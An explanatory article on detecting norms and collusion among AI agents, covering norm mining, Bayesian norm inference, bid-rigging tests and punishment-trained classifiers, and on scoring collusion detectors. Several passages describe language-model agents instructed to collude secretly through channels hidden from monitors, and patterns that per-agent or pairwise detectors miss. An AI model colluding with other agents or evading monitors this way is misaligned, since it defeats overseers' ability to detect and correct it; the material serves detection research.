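# Deep learning for detecting norms and collusion among AI agents

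## What norms, coordination and collusion are, and how a detector is scored

A norm detector is a program that uses the behaviour of a group of agents to infer which standards of conduct they follow or break. An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts with some independence. Several agents in one environment make a multi-agent system, such as pricing programs that sell in the same online market or copies of a language model that divide up an office task. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) also counts the firms in a supply chain as agents, and much of our knowledge about collusion comes from firms.

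The older detectors apply criteria that a person wrote down. In deep learning, a training procedure instead adjusts the many layers of a neural network until its output fits a large set of examples, so nobody has to state the pattern in advance. This could help detect coordination that no rule-writer thought of. The drawback is that the network returns a score without reasons, and somebody may want to shut down an agent or accuse its owner based on that score.

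In a made-up example, a committee of five agents buys laptops for a school district. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, have sent bids, and the evidence favors Alder's. The agents discuss the bids in a shared channel for four rounds and then vote. This format comes from published experiments. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, wrote 50 committee scenarios for testing collusion detectors. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, reran them with groups of three to eight agents. Each group faces one option that the evidence supports and another that a hidden subgroup may try to push through.

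### Norms

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group expects its members to follow. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, sorts them into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. For example, the school district's mandate to its committee might require members to disclose any contact with a supplier, forbid them to trade votes, and allow them to talk in private to divide up the reading.

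Such rules must be stated more strictly before a program can check them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) defines each norm by three parts: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the condition under which it applies, and the action it governs. Everything else is permitted. An agent violates an obligation by not performing the required action, and a prohibition by performing the forbidden one.

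*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) adds deadlines and results. An obligation has a trigger, a state that discharges it, and a period within which the agent must reach that state. For the committee's disclosure duty, the trigger would be contact with a supplier, the discharging state would be that the contact has been disclosed, and the period might be one round. A prohibition forbids an action only when it has a particular result. In the paper's simulated world, an agent may walk about, but it may not step into a cell that both holds apples and lies in foreign territory.

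A detector can also easily confuse two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what members of a group commonly do, while an injunctive norm is what the group demands of them. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a formal meeting, where most people sit silent and attentive (descriptive) and the rest keep quiet because they expect frowns if they talk (injunctive). On the laptop committee, the agents may always discuss price before delivery times, but this norm is only descriptive, because nobody would object if one of them started with delivery. They would object if one of them hid a message from a supplier, so the norm against doing that is injunctive.

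Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish conventions from essential norms. Everyone already wants to follow a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. An essential norm, such as not littering, restrains people who would gain by breaking it. Essential norms, including the ban on trading votes, need monitoring, so detectors are useful for them.

### Identifying norms and monitoring them

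Norm monitoring checks behaviour against norms that are already known. Dastani and colleagues describe its input as a record of observable behaviour together with a set of norms, and its output as a decision on whether the behaviour violates any of them. Norm identification, which many researchers call norm detection or norm mining, infers the norms from the behaviour alone. A monitor for the laptop committee takes the mandate and the message log, and reports that agent 3 never disclosed a contact. An identification program takes only the log, perhaps from fifty past meetings, and must infer the norm "members disclose contacts".

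One simple method counts how often each behaviour recurs and adds those above a set threshold to a list of candidate norms. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026), in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, reviewed 35 studies and found that counting can work in a large population where group norms dominate. With few agents, or agents that behave very differently from one another, it fails to separate personal habits from group rules. They conclude that telling the two apart requires evidence of enforcement or of a shared expectation. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because a behaviour can be rare without being forbidden. For example, the five agents never discuss the colour of the packaging, although no rule stops them.

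Mistakes of this kind cause errors in monitoring. If the identification program passes "price comes before delivery" to the monitor as an obligation, the monitor will flag an agent that only discussed the topics in an unusual order.

### Coordination and the kinds of collusion

Agents coordinate when their choices depend on one another. For example, agents 2 and 4 might split the work, with one checking prices and the other checking delivery records, and then each might base its vote partly on what the other found. This coordination benefits the district, and the district's mandate permits it.

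Agents can vote alike without coordinating. If all five agents are copies of one language model, they may all favour Birch because its bid uses phrasing that the model rates highly, even if no agent influenced another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats correlated decisions as necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together, and points out that either communication or a common cause can produce the correlation.

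Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants against the interests or rules of those they act for or deal with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* finds no universal definition but describes the general sense as secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. Collusion is often secret, but two agents can rig a vote in an open channel that nobody reads, and Mohsin and Rahman tested one of their detectors on recorded episodes in which agents colluded openly. Requiring intent is also awkward, since it is hard to say what a simple trading program intends, and a definition based on who gains and who loses avoids that problem.

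Now suppose agents 2 and 4 push for Birch, whose owner has promised their operators a commission. If the two exchange messages and agree on a plan, the collusion is explicit.

Tacit collusion needs no explicit agreement because the agents sustain it by adapting to each other. For example, over many purchases, agent 2 backs whichever supplier agent 4 favours, agent 4 returns the support next time, and each withdraws its support whenever the other fails to reciprocate. No message mentions a deal, so a test for tacit collusion has to be based on how each agent responds to the other.

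In secret collusion, the agents also hide their collusion from whoever oversees them. Mohsin and Rahman privately instruct their colluders to steer the group toward the unsupported option without being noticed. When there are two or more colluders, they also get a private channel that the monitor cannot access. Each public message can then look fine on its own, and only the overall pattern reveals the colluders.

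*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion could break down for AI agents whose communication looks very different from human communication. Two copies of one model might come to treat the order of bullet points in a message as a signal, and it isn't obvious whether that would be an explicit agreement or a tacit adaptation to each other's behavior.

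### Colluders can have norms of their own

In the repeated version of the story, agents 2 and 4 follow rules. Each has to back the other's favourite, each has to keep the arrangement out of the public channel, and each punishes a lapse by withdrawing support. This meets the stricter test that Alcaraz and colleagues set, since it comes with enforcement as well as repetition. A perfect identification program would report it as the norm of a two-member subgroup, and it would be right. (Current programs might not get that far. Of all the questions in their review, Alcaraz and colleagues found the fewest studies on sub-communities with separate norms.)

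But the same program could report a norm for the honest pair that splits the reading. The two pairs may look identical in the voting log, since each pair's votes are correlated across meetings. Finding this regularity therefore does not show that anything is wrong.

The mandate distinguishes the pairs because it permits shared reading and forbids traded votes. A collusion detector therefore needs a standard as well as evidence that the agents' choices depend on one another. The standard may be a rule, like the ban on vote trading, or an interest, like the district's interest in better laptops. Someone has to supply the standard because behavioural data doesn't contain it.

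Breaching the standard is not enough to count as collusion either. Mohsin and Rahman also ran episodes with a lone deceiver, an agent told to push the unsupported option and told that no other agent has this instruction. This agent breaks the committee's rules but colludes with no one. Mohsin and Rahman report these episodes separately from the collusive and honest ones.

### What goes into a detector and what comes out

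A hand-written rule uses only the quantities its author named. For example, "Flag two members if they voted together in at least 19 of the last 20 meetings and a supplier contacted both" uses votes and contact records, and returns yes or no. Anyone can check why it returned yes. More elaborate hand-written methods return norms. The algorithm in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) infers obligations and prohibitions from a set of runs, which are the sequences of states that a system passes through on its way to a goal.

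Training fits a learned detector's criterion to example cases, usually labelled to show which are collusive. The trained detector then takes a new case and returns a score. A case may consist of votes, messages, or activations, which are the internal numbers a neural network computes as it writes. Mohsin and Rahman compute a score for every agent in every round, combine the scores into one risk value for the whole group, and raise an alarm when that value passes a threshold.

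A detector trained on labelled examples still depends on a standard for collusion, set by the people who labelled them. It learns their decisions, including any mistakes. Some detectors avoid such labels by modelling normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. Dastani and colleagues describe this approach in computer security as anomaly detection, in contrast to misuse detection, which searches for signs of known attacks. An anomaly detector only identifies behaviour as unusual, so someone still has to determine whether that behaviour is bad.

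### Scoring a detector on ten cases

Suppose a detector has scored ten meetings of the laptop committee on a scale from 0 to 1. Four meetings were collusive and six were honest. The scores are invented.

| Meeting | What really happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | collusion | 0.96 |
| B | honest; two members shared the reading in private | 0.91 |
| C | collusion | 0.84 |
| D | collusion | 0.79 |
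| E | collusion | 0.72 |
| F | honest | 0.55 |
| G | honest | 0.41 |
| H | honest | 0.33 |
| I | honest | 0.20 |
| J | honest | 0.12 |

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a case. Recall (in statistics, the power of a test) is the share of collusive cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate (the type-I error rate) is the share of honest cases that it flags. With the threshold at 0.70, the detector flags meetings A to E, so recall is 4 out of 4, or 100%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 out of 6, or 17%. With the threshold at 0.95, it flags only A, so the false-alarm rate drops to zero and recall drops to 25%. Recall means little on its own, because a detector that flags every meeting has a recall of 100%.

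AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one collusive and one honest meeting. Meeting A outscores all six honest meetings, and C, D and E each outscore five, all but B. That makes 6 + 15 = 21 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

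A district that will accept no false accusations must set its threshold at 0.91 or above, and it then misses three of the four collusive meetings, even though the detector's AUROC looks respectable. AUROC gives every honest case equal weight, whereas recall at a strict threshold depends on the few honest cases with the highest scores.

Mohsin and Rahman warn of "a good AUROC hiding a useless alarm". They fix a false-alarm budget, usually 1%, and set the threshold so that at most that share of honest episodes raises an alarm. They tested detectors on 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 honest episodes, scored before the vote. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 and a recall of 45% at the 1% budget. Another, which they trained using Rose and colleagues' recipe, had an AUROC of 0.78 but a recall of only 6%.

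A strict false-alarm budget also requires many honest cases. In the ten meetings, a single false alarm gives a rate of 17%, so there are too few honest cases to measure a rate of 1%. With 1,900 honest episodes, 1% is 19 false alarms. To measure recall at 0.1%, Mohsin and Rahman had to enlarge the honest set to 3,894 episodes, and even then the result depends on about four false alarms.

The choice of honest test cases matters at least as much as their number. Without meeting B in the table, every collusive meeting outscores every honest one, so AUROC becomes 1 and recall reaches 100% with no false alarms, though the detector has not changed. In meeting B, two honest members talked in private, the kind of case most likely to resemble collusion. Mohsin and Rahman deliberately include such look-alikes among their honest cases. Some of their agents coordinate honestly in a private channel, some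 openly state a preference for one option, and others, called decliners, receive the instruction to collude and refuse it.

The evaluator must also decide which collusion attempts to include in the test. Every colluder voted for the option it had to push in only 412 of the 1,000 attempts, so a test restricted to successful collusion would leave out more than half of them. None of these measures gives the share of flags that are correct, because that share also depends on how common collusion is among the groups the detector monitors.

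## Writing rules first, and the coordination they cannot see

It makes sense to start with hand-written detectors, because anyone can trace how they get from the log to a verdict. Researchers have built several that infer norms without a neural network. Some learn from punishments, some from the choices of agents that follow the norms, and one from both.

### Mining a log for what precedes a punishment

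*Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) simulates a restaurant to test whether agents can work out that customers have to tip. The 50 agents include 25 customers who tip, 21 who don't, and 4 waiters, who punish some of the non-tippers. Each agent records nearby events from a fixed list of eight: arrive, order, eat, pay, tip, depart, wait and sanction.

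The agents analyse these records with association-rule mining, a technique for finding items that regularly occur together in a database, such as two products that shoppers often buy on the same trip. A missing tip leaves no entry in the log, so the algorithm has to find it by comparison:

1. Cut the log into short episodes, each covering the latest dealings between one customer and one waiter.
2. Separate the episodes that contain a punishment from the rest.
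3. List the sequences that recur in the episodes with a punishment. In the paper's example, "pay, depart" occurs in all of them.
4. Search the other episodes for longer sequences that contain "pay, depart". Here the search finds "pay, tip, depart", and the extra event becomes a candidate obligation: customers must tip after paying.

This usually produces several candidates. The algorithm has two frequency thresholds, one for step 3 and one for step 4. An agent got 9 candidates with both set to 100% and 57 with both set to 50%. The agent can't use frequency to choose between candidates that occur equally often, so it then asks a neighbour whether a candidate is a norm.

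The results depended heavily on how many events before the punishment the agent examined. Over 20 attempts with a window of one event, the agent identified tipping as the only candidate 5% of the time, listed it as one of several 65% of the time, and missed it 30% of the time. With a window of five events, it identified tipping as the only candidate 85% of the time. Longer windows brought no further gain, since at most five events precede a punishment in this restaurant.

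Prohibitions are easier to identify because the forbidden act appears in the log. The companion paper, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, uses a park where agents move, eat and litter, and where some agents punish litterers by yelling or shaking their heads. An observer records the sequences of events and looks for patterns that recur before a punishment. The observer still has to ask a neighbour afterwards, because if every litterer ate something first, eating precedes the yelling as regularly as littering does.

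In both simulations, the agents know in advance which actions are possible and which of those are punishments, and they have neighbours who answer questions about norms. Savarimuthu and colleagues admit that recognising a punishment is hard and assume a solution. They also admit that a neighbour can lie, and suggest asking several neighbours or breaking the supposed norm to see what happens.

These assumptions fit tipping much better than collusion. On the laptop committee, agent 2 punishes agent 4 by not voting for agent 4's favourite supplier, and in the log this looks like any other vote. Asking the two colluders to confirm their norm is unlikely to help either.

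Agents that infer norms from punishments can also miss a norm that everyone obeys. After the waiters in the restaurant stopped punishing at iteration 300, all the agents had dropped the tipping norm from their lists by iteration 500, and they recovered it only after the punishments resumed. In the park, too, an agent deletes a norm when it finds no more punishments, even if they stopped because nobody litters any more. Dastani and colleagues also point out that some social norms involve no sanctions at all.

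### Inferring norms from what obedient agents avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* infers norms from compliance instead. Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London, but none ever do. A ban on transit through London would explain that.

The algorithm needs a plan library, which lists the ways to achieve each goal and breaks every plan down into tasks and subtasks. For each observed run, a plan recogniser identifies which plan the agent was following. A planner then generates all the other plans that would have achieved the same goal from the same starting point. Any task or state that appears in an alternative but not in the observed plan becomes a possible prohibition, which the algorithm deletes as soon as any agent performs that task or enters that state. For obligations, the algorithm starts with every conceivable one and deletes those that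 some run did not fulfil.

This works without punishments, but only if nobody breaks a norm. If one traveller changes planes in London, the algorithm drops the ban on doing so from its list. A second version tolerates violations by counting the evidence for and against each norm and accepting the norm when the ratio of the two passes a threshold.

The evidence that the method works is thin. The paper mentions an unpublished test on a simulated road network, in which a simpler version of the algorithm identified the prohibited and obligatory places when every driver complied. With only a few runs, it also produced many false obligations. The paper lists other likely sources of error. For example, if drivers avoid a road because it is slow, the algorithm may report it as forbidden.

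The plan library is the bigger obstacle for collusion detection. It has to match the plans the agents actually use, and it must not change. Such a library is plausible for drivers on a known road map, but nobody has one for a committee of language models that can write any message.

### Weighing each norm against no norm

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combine both kinds of evidence. They represent behaviour as movement through a graph, where each node is a state and each edge is an action. A candidate norm might require an agent to reach node *n* eventually, forbid it from ever entering *n*, or say that after node *c* the next node must (or must not) be *n*. The program compares each candidate with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all, and updates the odds after every observation:

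new odds = old odds × P(observation, if the norm holds) / P(observation, if there are no norms)

In an invented example, a member of the laptop committee has four equally convenient ways to check a bid, one of which is a private call to the supplier, and the candidate norm forbids that call. With no norms, the member picks each method with probability 1/4. Cranefield and colleagues assume that an agent complies 99% of the time, choosing at random among the permitted methods, and chooses at random among all the methods the other 1% of the time. If the norm holds, each permitted method therefore has probability 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 1/4, or 0.3325. Each time the member uses a permitted method, the odds that the norm holds grow by a factor of 0.3325/0.25, or 1.33. Starting from odds of 0.5, ten such choices raise the odds to about 8.7, while a single private call divides them by 100.

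Punishments affect the odds of the norm separately. In the experiments, an observer notices a violation with probability 0.99 and then punishes it with probability 0.99, while an unjustified punishment follows any step with probability 0.01. A rebuke after the private call therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 98, which almost exactly cancels the reduction from the call itself. If no rebuke follows, the odds fall by a further factor of 50.

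The program needs even more advance information than the other two methods. Someone has to supply the set of candidate norms, the agents' plans and goals, and the rates of compliance, punishment and unjustified punishment.

In return, it did much better in a comparison on a random graph with 35 nodes. Cranefield and colleagues had each method infer norms from 20 observations, and an agent then planned according to those norms. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of the agent's plans that complied with the real norms. The second is the share of all truly permitted plans that the agent recognised as permitted.

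| Probability of violation | Bayesian odds | Rule mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.6 | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The zeros occurred because plan recognition inferred too many norms, 25 to 27 on average, and these ruled out every plan that was actually allowed.

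The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method because the real norms were in its own format, as Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge, and the simulated agents chose their plans by the same procedure that its formula assumes. Even so, about a third or more of the resulting plans broke a real norm. The agent also adopted the top-ranked candidates (usually 18 of them) whether or not they were more likely than no norm. That is sensible for a newcomer trying to avoid trouble, but an auditor who worked this way would find norms in every group.

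Some norms cannot be distinguished by observing behaviour, even with unlimited data. Suppose the only routes from *a* to *d* go through *b* or *c*. A ban on going from *a* to *b* then produces the same behaviour as a duty to go from *a* to *c*.

### A pattern that appears only in threes

All these methods look for norms about what one agent does, or what one customer owes one waiter. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* explicitly assumes that the agents' actions don't interfere with one another. But collusion is a relation between agents, and it can be impossible to detect by examining each agent separately.

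Suppose three pricing programs each set a high or a low price every day, and the number of high prices is always even. Only four of the eight possible outcomes ever occur, each on a quarter of the days:

| Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0 |
| high | high | low | 2 |
| high | low | high | 2 |
| low | high | high | 2 |

The programs can do this easily. Programs 1 and 2 each toss a coin and send the results to program 3, which goes high if the two coins differ.

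Any two of the three programs' prices determine the third. But each program's prices look like coin tosses on their own, with two highs and two lows in each column. Programs 1 and 2 produce low-low, high-high, high-low and low-high equally often, as two independent programs would, and the same holds for the other two pairs. A rule that flags suspicious individual programs would therefore miss the coordination, and so would a rule that flags pairs whose prices match too often.

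This pattern is a clear example of dependence that exists only in the group as a whole. Real colluders have little reason to follow this exact pattern, and it doesn't show that customers pay more.

Once someone has thought of this pattern, a one-line rule can test for it by counting the high prices each day and flagging the three programs if the count is always even. If the programs chose their prices by independent coin tosses, the count would be even on half of all days on average, so it would be even ten days in a row with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. Ten even counts in a row are therefore fairly strong evidence against three programs already under suspicion.

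Economists have also written explicit tests on joint outcomes. Aradillas-Lopez and Kosenkova (2022), in *A nonparametric test for cooperation in discrete games*, consider players who pursue a shared, symmetric objective. Once the players are matched on their observable characteristics, there should be a class of outcomes in which every rearrangement of the same choices is equally likely. The three pricing programs satisfy this condition, since each sets the single low price equally often. Three players tossing fair coins independently would satisfy it too, so passing the test would not prove cooperation, though failing it would count against this form of cooperation.

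### Paying for the search

Investigators usually don't know which three programs to test. A market with 20 programs has 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 possible triples. If all 20 programs are independent, each triple has a 1/1024 chance of an even count on ten days running, so on average 1.1 triples will match by chance. One match after ten days is therefore about what an investigator should expect without any collusion.

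More data solves this problem. After 20 days, the expected number of innocent matches is 1,140/2^20, or about 1 in 920. This is roughly as strong as the evidence from ten days of data on three programs named in advance, for example in a tip from a former employee.

The investigator needs more data if the pattern is also unknown. There are 70 ways to choose four permitted outcomes out of eight, some much more obvious than the even count. Trying all 70 on every triple means 79,800 tests, and ten days of prices would then produce about 78 chance matches. Getting back to the same level of assurance takes around 26 days. Detection is also harder if the colluders sometimes break their pattern. If the investigator knows to look for even counts but allows up to two exceptions in 20 days, the expected number of chance matches rises from about 0.001 to 0.23.

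Larger subgroups add more tests. Twenty programs form about a million subgroups of all sizes, and testing each for an even count would require about 30 days of prices. The larger search needs little extra data because each additional day halves the number of chance matches. Computation is harder, since doubling the number of subgroups doubles the work. Scan statistics, which search many subgroups for the most unusual one, have to correct for the size of the search in the same way.

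A learned detector doesn't need anyone to think of the pattern beforehand, but it must be able to represent that pattern. A neural network with a hidden layer can represent an even count, but a detector that only adds up the programs' weighted prices can't, because no single price carries any information about it.

But the network has to find the pattern in data, so it has the same search problem as the rule-writer. With only ten days of prices from one market of 20 programs, it can be misled by the same chance matches. Training on many other markets, labeled to show who colluded, can narrow the search. After enough examples of even counts, the detector no longer has to consider the 69 other patterns. It still has to identify the three programs involved in the new market, which takes about 20 days of prices, as before.

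### Dependence without any agreement

If the search succeeds and chance is no longer a plausible explanation, the agents' choices depend on something in common, though not necessarily an agreement.

Even the three-way pattern can arise innocently. Three delivery robots might run at high speed when their batteries are full and at low speed otherwise. On three days out of four, their depot has power and charges two of the three robots, chosen at random. The number of fast robots is then always zero or two, and the four possible outcomes are equally common. Even if the robots never exchanged messages, their data would look exactly like those of the pricing programs.

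Shared costs are a common example of this problem. In the made-up figures below, Alder and Birch bid for four laptop contracts, and both buy memory chips at the market price. Alder normally adds $300 to the chip cost, and Birch adds $320.

| Contract | Chip cost | Alder's bid | Birch's bid | Alder's remainder | Birch's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $510 | $530 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | $300 | $610 | $610 | +10 | −10 |
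| 3 | $400 | $690 | $730 | −10 | +10 |
| 4 | $500 | $790 | $810 | −10 | −10 |

The two firms' bids rise almost together, so a rule that flags correlated bids would flag both firms for collusion. The last two columns show what remains of each bid after subtracting the chip cost and the normal margin. These remainders have the same sign twice and opposite signs twice, so their correlation is zero.

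Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, turned this idea into a formal test for auctions in which firms submit sealed bids and the lowest bid wins. In their simplest example, a firm's cost is

cost = *a* + *b* × distance + private shock

where *a* covers whatever affects all firms equally, such as the size of the job, and distance is how far the firm is from the site. Competing firms know these public facts about each other but not the private shocks, which are independent. Their bids must therefore be independent once the analyst has controlled for all the public information about costs. Bajari and Ye call this conditional independence. Cartels often violate it, because the members who have agreed to lose submit "phantom" bids that they choose with the designated winner's bid in mind.

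They also require exchangeability, which means that with costs held constant, a firm should bid the same way whoever its rivals are. A firm that bids less aggressively against one particular competitor violates this condition.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to highway seal-coating contracts in the American Midwest. Most firms passed. Two pairs, firm 2 with firm 4 and firm 2 with firm 5, failed at least one test, and the owners of all three firms had earlier sanctions for bid rigging in this market. Bajari and Ye then asked two industry veterans what profit margins were realistic and compared three explanations of the bids: no collusion, collusion by the first pair, and collusion by the second. Both collusive explanations implied margins far above what the veterans found plausible, so the competitive explanation ended up with a probability close to 1, despite the failed tests and past sanctions.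 Bajari and Ye do not regard these results as proof and recommend the tests as a first step that can justify further investigation.

Testing many pairs produces false alarms here as well. Seven firms in their data had a market share above 5%, which makes 21 pairs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about one honest pair on average.

The conditional independence test also depends on the analyst knowing everything the firms know. If the chip price were missing from the data, Alder's and Birch's remainders would move together and the test would wrongly indicate collusion. Bid screens, which look for unusual statistics in the bids, have the same problem, and so do neural networks, which can't correct for a cost missing from their input. The test can also miss collusion. Bajari and Ye note that a clever cartel could submit bids that satisfy both conditions, although they knew of no real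 case. An analyst who checks the remainders only in pairs would miss the three pricing programs, because full independence requires more than independent pairs.

Competing firms may also charge similar prices because they use a pricing program from the same outside developer. Harrington (2024) studies this case. Since similar prices prove little here, he asks whether the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the program. If they did, the adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters, but if each firm decided independently, it should not depend on that number.

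When the agents are copies of one language model, an experiment can replace some of the statistics. If all five members of the laptop committee vote for Birch, the district can give the same bids and instructions to five fresh copies that cannot communicate with each other. If these copies also choose Birch nearly every time, the shared model is enough to explain the unanimous vote. If they split between the suppliers, something in the meeting probably influenced the vote, though it might have been an honest argument in the open channel.

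## Training a neural network to recognise a group's norms

People who train a neural network to recognise norms still make most of the decisions that determine what it learns. They choose what the network receives as input, where its labels come from, which kind of model to train, and how to test it on behaviour that was not in its training data.

Suppose a school district wants a network that recognises forbidden conduct in its purchasing committees. If the network is trained only on votes, it can't learn a norm about disclosing contacts with suppliers, so the district gives it the messages too. Someone then has to label past conduct as acceptable or not. The model has to suit the data. A network designed for images won't help with a message log, and a model that reads one message at a time can't learn a norm about the order of messages. The district should hold back entire meetings for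 the final test. If it trains on the first three rounds of a meeting and tests on the fourth, the network may do well just by recognising the suppliers' names.

The labels are the hardest part, and researchers have tried several sources.

### Learning from public punishments

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses punishments as labels and places its agents in two simulated games. In the first, 16 agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent gains by leaving the planting to others. In the second game, apples grow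 well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

Agents can zap each other at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Every agent receives a record of each zap in the group and each time an agent had another in range but did not fire.

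These records supply the labels. A zap counts as disapproval, and an unused chance to zap counts as approval. The input is an 88 by 88 pixel colour image of what the potential punisher saw just before deciding. One image is enough because each agent's colour shows what it did most recently. An agent that has just planted a red berry turns red, and one that eats without planting usually turns grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to catching a child with chocolate all over its face, which tells you the child took the cookie even if you didn't see it happen.

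Each agent trains its own classifier, a small convolutional network (a type that scans images for local patterns), to output the probability *p* of a zap. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this penalty:

penalty = −log *p* if a zap followed, and −log(1 − *p*) if none did

If the network outputs 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when a zap follows and 2.30 when none does.

Zaps are rare, so each round of training draws 32 cases with a zap and 1,024 without, and gives the two sets equal total weight. With this weighting, a score above 0.5 means that the group punishes a behaviour more often than average, even if most instances go unpunished. Suppose that members of the laptop committee rebuke 2 out of 10 traded votes and 1 out of 100 other votes. An ordinary classifier that could tell the two kinds of vote apart would give a traded vote a score of 0.2, the actual frequency of rebukes.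 With equal weighting, the score is the share of rebuked votes that were trades (2/3), divided by the sum of that share and the share of unrebuked votes that were trades (8/107), which is about 0.90.

### A motive to punish with the group

The classifier also affects how its agent behaves. In the berry game, an agent earns a bonus of 0.2 for a zap when its classifier's score is at least 0.5, and loses 0.4 when the score is lower. In the pollution game, the bonus is 1 and the penalty is 2. An agent that doesn't zap gets neither. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its points plus these bonuses and penalties, so it learns to punish what others punish and to avoid punishment itself.

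Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier partway through, after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the pollution game. When they kept training it in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They aren't sure why. Agents may have zapped some cooperative agents while experimenting, and the classifiers may have learned to recommend this. Or the classifiers may have forgotten a norm once everybody obeyed it, because there were no new violations to learn from. The rule-mining agents in the restaurant similarly dropped the tipping norm after the punishments stopped. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also prevents the classifier from learning a new norm.

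In both the berry game (20 runs) and the pollution game (10 runs), groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average than groups that used the same learning algorithm without it. In the berry game, the leading colour grew to cover more than half of the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from a change in how agents used their zaps. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves also beat the baseline, but by less.

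The classifier's accuracy is harder to interpret. Vinitsky and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on punished and unpunished cases. They used a trial run, in which this figure passed 0.9, to choose when to freeze the classifier, and it stayed fairly high afterwards. The later accuracy isn't an independent test on new behaviour, because the agents earn bonuses for zapping when the classifier predicts a zap and so help to make its predictions come true. An auditor would need to test the classifier on a group that doesn't respond to its predictions.

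### Norms that serve nobody well

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If all the agents eat equally many berries, they average 1.5 points per berry from a red field and 1 from a blue field. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that the agents sometimes happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant. The classifiers then learn to label planting blue as approved, and the bonuses reinforce the habit. The blue norm has some use, since any single colour grows faster than a mixture, but either of the other colours would have been better for the group.

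Vinitsky and colleagues consider it realistic that their agents can adopt arbitrary and harmful norms, because human societies have such norms too. They warn that in some other games the agents might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

A classifier that learns from punishments could also learn the norms of colluders. Suppose several pricing programs keep prices high and undercut any program in the group that lowers its price. If the designer counts the undercutting as punishment, the classifier will learn to flag the initial price cuts instead of the high prices.

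The classifier also needs a visible sign of the behaviour in a single image. The games provide one by colouring the agents, but an agent that trades votes doesn't change colour. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving a future version short video clips of what happened before each punishment. But a clip would have to include both halves of a trade, which may be several meetings apart on the laptop committee.

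### Asking a language model to judge

A person can give a language model the norms in plain English, so the model doesn't need a history of punishments. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) is an early pilot study of this approach. The team generated 80 stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as "Emily entered the sunroom", with a few irrelevant events like a whistling kettle mixed in. They wrote ten household norms, including a ban on entering an occupied bathroom and a duty to keep most fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator. Three people judged each story against all ten norms, and the majority answer counted as correct.

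He and colleagues then gave the same task to three models that are now several generations old. They break down the errors only for the best and worst models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 86% | 49% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 81% | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 19% | 32% |
| Always answering "no violation" | about 80% | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows from the other figures but is not in the study itself. The models' accuracies and error rates imply that the human judges found a violation in about a fifth of the 800 cases, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 80% of the time. ChatGPT-4's accuracy of 86% is only about six percentage points better than that. Llama 2 did worse than guessing, since it flagged a larger share of the honest cases than of the violations.

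The comparison may be a little unfair to the models. They could answer "cannot be determined", and ChatGPT-4 often did. The human judges had the same option but never used it, so He and colleagues counted this answer as "no violation". ChatGPT-4 may have given this answer for some of the violations it was counted as missing. The answer might even have been sensible for norms such as "the person closest to the phone must pick it up", because the models had no floor plan of the house.

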